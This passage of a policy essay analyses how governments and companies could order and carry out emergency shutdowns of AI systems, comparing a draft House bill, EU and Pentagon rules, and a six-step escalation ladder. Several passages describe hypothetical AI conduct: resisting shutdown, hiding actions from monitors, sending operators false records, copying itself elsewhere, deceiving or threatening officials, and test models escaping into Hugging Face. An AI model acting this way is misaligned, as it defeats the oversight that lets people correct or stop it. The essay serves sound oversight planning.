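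Only the Secretary must agree to a shutdown. The two other officials must be consulted and could argue against it, but they couldn't veto it. The draft has no provision for when one of them can't be reached. A Secretary might decide that an unanswered call was consultation enough, while a more cautious one might wait, fearing a ruling like the one against the two-member National Labor Relations Board.

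Waiting for all four officials could cause a long delay. If each independently had a 90% chance of answering within the hour, the chance of reaching all four in that time would be only 66%, compared with 90% for the Secretary alone. The real figures may be better, because senior officials have deputies and staffed operations centres. But a cyberattack on government communications, which an AI system might attempt, could cut off all four at once. Congress could remove the doubt with a fallback rule under which the Secretary must try to reach the others for, say, 30 minutes and may then act alone and inform them afterwards.

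The draft is more definite about what happens after an order:

- The company must comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order.
- It may ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order remains in force meanwhile.
- If the Secretary doesn't answer the request within five days, the law treats this as a refusal.
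- The company may also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.
- Disobeying can cost up to $20 million a day.

The system therefore stays on if no one responds before the Secretary has acted, but stays off if no one responds afterward. This is sensible if a wrongful shutdown does less harm than leaving a dangerous system running, but it depends heavily on whether the first official can be found.

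The Secretary may give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The definition also includes a system that resists a shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor or pursues a goal its developer didn't intend, so the government wouldn't always have to wait for deaths or damage on that scale. Pursuing an unintended goal could cover fairly minor misbehaviour, which leaves the Secretary wide discretion, but an order must be proportionate to the incident.

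The definition excludes events during red-teaming or other structured testing, so it may not cover the incident that prompted the bill. The models that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing a test of their hacking skills. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment. The officials would need to settle such a question quickly, perhaps with poor information, before they could agree that the power existed.

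The draft before the U.S. House of Representatives also has no procedure for a company's duty manager to verify that a shutdown order received by telephone or e-mail is genuine, although later regulations could add one. Nuclear crews check launch messages against sealed codes. Without a similar check, a rival or a foreign government might shut down an American AI service by impersonating the Secretary, and a manager who feared this might ignore a real order.

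The bill would require companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model, but not to practise using them. It also wouldn't require the government to test how long the Secretary takes to reach the other officials, though such a test would cost little and wouldn't interrupt any AI service.

### Other rules for stopping and waiting

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch with the companies. A company could then act without first reaching an official, but an unwilling company could leave its model running. Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill when Kennedy introduced it in September 2026. On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order that directs state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models. Stan reports that the officials must also check regularly that it works. Of these three American measures, Newsom's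 comes closest to requiring rehearsal, although a test of the switch wouldn't necessarily include the people who have to decide to use it.

The authorities in Brussels have had the power to withdraw a model from the European Union market since August 2026, according to Constantin. Ending sales is slower and narrower than an emergency stop, because it doesn't by itself switch off every copy that customers already run.

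Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act also sets a two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Any two qualified people can do this, so it is a 2-of-n rule. If no second person responds, the organisation may not act on the match.

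That default protects an innocent person from arrest on one officer's mistaken judgement, though less so if both people look at the same blurred image. It could also let a suspect leave a station while the officer looks for a colleague. The Act allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the second check is disproportionate under European or national law, so the rule may not apply in some of the cases where delay matters most. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for this category.

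The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that, if communications fail or deteriorate, the weapon doesn't select and attack targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. The operator's earlier choice works as a narrow advance delegation, because the weapon may attack a chosen target without contact but can't choose a new one. As with Britain's letters of last resort, the choice can't take account of later events. For example, a truck that carried ammunition when the operator selected it may be carrying refugees after the link fails.

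For weapons that can select targets without further human involvement, the directive requires approval from three senior officials before development and again before use in the field. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. This is a 3-of-3 rule with a fallback to one named official. The fallback avoids the uncertainty in the House bill because it is clear who may waive the approvals, but it also lets one person remove a check when there is pressure to hurry.

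Governments may also need to reach each other. After a summit in September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Neither government needs the other's permission to stop a system on its own territory, so the channel isn't a quorum. But it could help one side find out whether a cyberattack came from the other government or from an AI system that had escaped its operators. For that, officials must keep the channel staffed and ensure it doesn't share equipment with networks the escaped system might disable.

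### Finding the person who holds the switch

Even if the right officials agree at once, somebody else usually has to carry out the order. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how the decision takes effect. They describe six rungs of increasingly drastic action:

| Action | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
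|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | The developer, or the company using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | The developer or a cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the building | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
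| 5. Force a network disconnection | Several network companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested |
| 6. Cut the electricity | A utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the system uses computers abroad |

In one example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks the system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It sends the firm false records, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer may understand the danger better than anyone but has no control over the adapted system or the machines it runs on.

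The House bill might not cover this firm, because it applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology and offer it to others. A mid-sized firm would probably not qualify. The developer might be large enough, but an order to the developer wouldn't stop a copy it can't control. The Secretary could change the definition through regulations, but not during an emergency.

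Cutting the power, the last resort, is also less reliable than it sounds. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it quickly. Data centres also have backup supplies, which kept them running in two recent events that severed their grid connections. If a private operator refuses to act, the realistic route is a court order, which takes time. The analysis covers only American authority and assumes that the system can't quickly copy itself elsewhere. If it can move faster than officials can find it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

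The upper rungs can fail because the developer won't act, can't act or has lost control of its own tools. They can also fail because, as Colgan and colleagues put it, "no one can agree quickly enough" that control has been lost. A capable system could cause all of these failures by deceiving or threatening the people who would order the shutdown, so the failures are far from independent. If each of the first five rungs failed one time in five for unrelated reasons, all five would fail together about once in 3,000 emergencies. If one emergency in 100 involved a system able to defeat all five, the chance would rise to about one in 100. Another rung would hardly lower that chance unless the system couldn't interfere with it.

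*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, focuses on who owns each switch in approaching the same problem. The owner is whoever has the technical control to carry out a stop, which may not be the company that built the model. Before issuing an order, officials have to know where the incident started, the least disruptive measure that would end it, who can take that measure and how to contact them. They also need a way to check that the measure worked.

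Some measures need only one owner, such as a developer cancelling a single customer's access. Stopping a system that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several owners to act together. If an order has to reach ten network companies, and each independently has a 95% chance of acting in time, all ten will do so only 60% of the time. This resembles a 10-of-10 quorum, although nobody adopted it as a rule. Large AI services are also harder to stop because developers spread a model over many data centres so that no single fault can shut it down.

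A current list of owners, with night-time contacts and deputies, would be one of the cheapest improvements. It would help little if it depended on the network that had failed, as many Rogers employees' phones did.

A year earlier, Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND (2025) had treated the problem as one of emergency planning in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They defined loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose system, with potentially catastrophic consequences. Colgan and colleagues adopt this definition and contrast loss of control with misuse and ordinary breakdowns, where there is usually an owner whom the authorities can order to act. A plan for loss of control has to work even when the usual owner is contributing to the problem.

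In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) put more emphasis on authority. They consider it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. This is compatible with Colgan's complaint about implementation. A utility may do nothing if two officials give it conflicting instructions, and even an official with undisputed authority cannot carry out a shutdown if the person who controls the switch is asleep.

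### When the shutdown is the mistake

The case for making AI easy to stop is strongest when stopping does little harm and can be reversed. In August 2026 OpenAI paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. The pause was expensive and delayed its work, but customers could still use the models already released. Stopping a public service is different, because Critch and Krueger's warning about societies that come to depend on an AI system applies to mistaken shutdown orders as well as malicious ones.

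How sure staff need to be before stopping an AI system depends partly on the cost of a false alarm, as it does on an oil platform. If failing to stop a dangerous system would cause $100 million in damage, staff should pause an experiment once the chance of real danger exceeds 0.1%, assuming the pause costs $100,000. If stopping a public service would cost $10 million, they should do so only when the chance exceeds 10%. The same alarm might therefore justify stopping the experiment but not the service, even if both run the same model.

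Intermediate measures reduce the conflict. Under the House bill, the Secretary would have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, disable one of its abilities or move its users to an earlier version. If slowing the public service costs $1 million and prevents half of the $100 million damage, it is better than doing nothing once the chance of danger exceeds 2%, and a full shutdown is better only above 18%. People whose estimates differ but fall between 2% and 18% can therefore still agree to slow the service. One person on duty could have authority to slow it, while a shutdown could require two or three people.

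Slowing an AI system down may not make it less dangerous. A model that has already stolen a password may need only a few seconds to use it, and the slowdown might warn it that somebody has noticed.

Mistaken stops must also be reversible. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced a monitor for long working sessions that can pause the model and alert the user, who may let it continue if the alarm was false. This limits the harm from each mistaken stop. But users want their work finished, and after many false alarms they may let the model continue without checking. For a serious alarm, it would be safer if someone without a stake in the task decided whether to resume.

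The House bill could create the opposite problem. If the Secretary shut down a safe service by mistake and then became unreachable, the company's request for reconsideration would fail automatically after five days. At $10 million a day, that wait alone would cost $50 million, and the company would still need a court to lift the order. Congress could instead make an emergency order expire after a day or two unless a larger group of officials renewed it. But an attack that kept the officials apart would then let a dangerous system restart, so the order would have to remain in force for as long as they couldn't meet.
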